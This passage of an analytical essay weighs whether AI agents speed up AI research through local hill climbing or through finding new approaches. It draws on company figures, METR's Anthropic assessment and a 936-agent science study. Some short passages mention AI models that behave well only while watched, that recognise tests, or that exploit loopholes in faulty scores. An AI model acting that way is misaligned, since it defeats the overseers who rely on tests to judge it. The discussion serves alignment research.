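The effect could also be harmful. When agents quickly perfect the current approach, the first version of any new one looks worse. Language models have abandoned a good method for a similar reason, because their first kernel was slow. A laboratory that funds whatever raises the score this month might then take longer to move to a new approach.

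### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude did no work with full autonomy, but over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people.

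Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers this estimate as a measure of how far AI is building its own successor. The estimate does not separate the search for new approaches from the development of known ones. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's tasks belong to the search for new approaches. Claude could lead all the other tasks, for a score of 98%, while people still found every new approach. It could also lead the entire search and score only 26%. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that such shares don't account for how AI changes which work a company does. If a laboratory runs a thousand extra tuning experiments because they have become cheap, the share led by AI rises even though people have not handed over any existing work.

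OpenAI's figures from November have a similar limitation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Someone has to define each task and what counts as success before its completion can be counted, so these figures measure how well agents carry out research that already has a direction.

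A test at Anthropic came closer to measuring how well an AI system chooses a research direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But the best next step in a session usually belongs to the approach the session is already following, so the test probably measures local search more than global search.

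Counting output does not help much either. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed what a large rise in code per engineer at Anthropic implies for the speed of research. One reader replied from experience that when code is easier to produce, a company can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors,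 was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

Things may have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the report. Either way, both accounts concern how much AI contributes, and new approaches could matter a lot or hardly at all under both. The illustrative model predicts no overall acceleration once agents have used up an approach, but the same would happen if agents were good at finding new approaches and experiments had to wait for processors.

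### A doubling at Anthropic

In the most thorough outside investigation, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance probably explains about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

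Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculated how much faster researchers must be working to produce such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the runs grow no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two matter equally:

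speed of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed then takes nine times the labour. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. She tentatively puts the current figure at ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour would multiply r in the illustrative model by √10, from 0.5 to about 1.6. First-year progress would double, from 0.39 to 0.79, while progress over five years would rise by only 9%. The starting values are invented, so the match with METR's estimate is a coincidence. But the model shows that progress can double over one year with almost no long-term gain.

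Another of METR's conclusions is harder to reconcile with that pessimistic case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If agents had been using up a small, fixed stock of improvements for a year, some slowdown should have been visible. The stock may be large, or new approaches may have kept arriving. It may also be too early to tell, since METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped to choose between these explanations.

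Even if new approaches kept arriving, they might not have come from AI. According to a summary by Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

It is hard to tell from a capability index why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on one such index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. If these were the cause, a new approach nearly doubled the pace of progress at a time when AI did little research. The acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025 is about as large and would look much the same on a graph of scores, but METR attributes most of the current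 acceleration to AI assistance.

### A society of 936 agents

A large number of agents might make up for how rarely each one produces new ideas. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on this. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for 12 weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work.

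Their largest thread was continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' core studies on this subject with human papers from major conferences:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

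Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test set-up that the agents had built themselves, and offered no solution.

The comparison disadvantages the agents because conferences select papers partly for novelty, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. A second comparison used 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which were not told who had written each text, rated the human work only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty and the agents' work 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour. However, a language model that reads only the text may misjudge whether an idea is new. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) sums up the study as finding more rigour than in human research but far fewer novel concepts.

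A low rate of new ideas would not matter much if agents were numerous and their ideas differed. Twenty per cent of 125 studies is 25 new contributions in 12 weeks. At these rates, agents would need to write 4.5 times as many papers as people to make as many new contributions, which agents that are cheap to run could easily do.

But repeating the same idea does not add independent attempts. Suppose each independent attempt has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular breakthrough. Then 936 independent attempts have a 61% chance of finding it. If all the agents in a laboratory follow the same lead, there are only 35 independent attempts, and the chance is 3.4%. Something like this seems to have happened on a smaller scale in controlled trials, where agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

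The agents did not build much on one another's work either. Their chains of citations were no deeper than in a random baseline, which counts against the view that many small steps add up. They also ruled out directions too quickly. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. On a shared server, such a mistake can steer other agents away from an idea that nobody has tested properly.

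Other groups of agents have done better on problems with a clear measure of success. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes agents from several model families that chose their own directions and shared a literature. On 12 mathematical construction problems and two further case studies, they obtained new results on five problems, including an arrangement of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, report that their research agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers. In both cases, people had already stated the problem and decided how to score a solution. The 936 agents had to do more of this themselves, and their work looked weakest there.

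### Alignment research

Many questions in alignment research have no score. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which depends mainly on argument. Testing whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic is empirical. Judging whether good behaviour in today's tests is evidence about a far more capable model that could recognise the tests is largely conceptual. Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be harder to automate safely, because people find it harder to judge whether the results are good.

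An agent needs a score to hill climb, and conceptual work rarely provides one. But the distinction between experimental and conceptual work is not the same as the one between local and global search, because an experiment can test a very unusual idea and a conceptual paper can make a small correction to an old argument.

The 936-agent study shows that the agents' judgement depended heavily on being able to run programs. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly mentioned the limitation. When an agent turned criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, it could tell which ones mattered, and 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion. An argument about how future models might behave has no data to run such a program on, so agents would have to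 review it by reading, which they did badly in this study.

Agents could fix the failures people can measure and leave the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model causes 100 serious failures a year, of which benchmarks cover 80. Agents eliminate 90% of the measured failures, leaving 8, and do nothing about the other 20, so the total falls by 72%. But if the developer responds to the good scores by using the model three times as widely, the unmeasured failures rise from 20 to 60. A single unmeasured failure could also be worse than all the others together, for instance if the model had learned to behave well only while someone was watching. In a small example of this problem, a method produced by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did well on one prompt injection benchmark but barely helped on another.

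Limited global search could also change the balance between capabilities and safety. If companies can make models more capable by raising scores, while alignment needs new concepts, faster local search will speed up capabilities more than alignment. If large gains in capability also need new approaches, progress on both will slow once current approaches stop producing gains, and people will have more time for the conceptual work that alignment needs. METR's finding of no strongly diminishing returns gives little reason to count on that extra time.

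Carlsmith also offers the optimistic reply that automated empirical work could help automate the rest. Agents could run very many experiments on how to supervise models, how to read their internal workings and how the effects of training carry over to new situations. Better tools from this work would help people judge whether a model was giving its honest best answer to a question nobody can check. In the illustrative model, local work would then shorten the wait for new approaches.

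The main question is whether good judgement carries over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Researchers can partly test this by withholding answers they already know, but they cannot test it directly on the questions that matter most, because they have no answers to compare. The mathematical proofs of 2026 give some grounds for hope, since they show that AI can find new concepts when a computer can check the result. Some alignment problems may be possible to state precisely in mathematics, but someone would still have to judge whether proving the statement makes a real system safe.

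### Who should do what

If agents mainly improve nearby solutions, people should choose the directions and agents should develop them. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) takes this position, describing autonomous agents as hill climbers with a limited range of ideas and proposing that they work alongside human researchers. People used an early version of its system to help extend an unusual way of training neural networks, then checked and edited the resulting paper, which a conference accepted. Programmers already divide their work similarly. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This shows what people delegate, though, and agents may be able to plan more than people let them.

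People can also steer research without choosing each project. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents acting as principal investigators compete for computing power through calls for proposals, reviews and grants. A person decides how much computing power each call gets, and could reserve some for approaches that have no good results yet. The reviews would need care, because agents that favour the leading approach would recreate the crowding seen among the 936.

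If AI systems reliably find distant solutions, people have less reason to supply directions. Their main tasks would be to choose which problems matter, make sure the formal problem statement matches what they want, and understand the answers well enough to use them. Requiring human approval for agents' more unusual proposals would then be a mistake, because specialists are likely to misjudge ideas far from their own.

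If repeated local improvement is enough, good measurement is the scarce resource. Human effort should then go into hidden tests, checks for cheating and ways to measure things that nobody measures yet. A faulty score does more damage as search gets faster, because agents find its loopholes sooner.

A laboratory that doesn't know which view is right can hedge with little loss of progress. In the illustrative model, moving a fifth of the agents' effort from local improvement to searching for new approaches lowers r from 5 to 4, which cuts first-year progress by about 1% and barely changes five-year progress. If the search shortens the wait for the next approach by only six months, from five years to four and a half, average progress rises by 11%.
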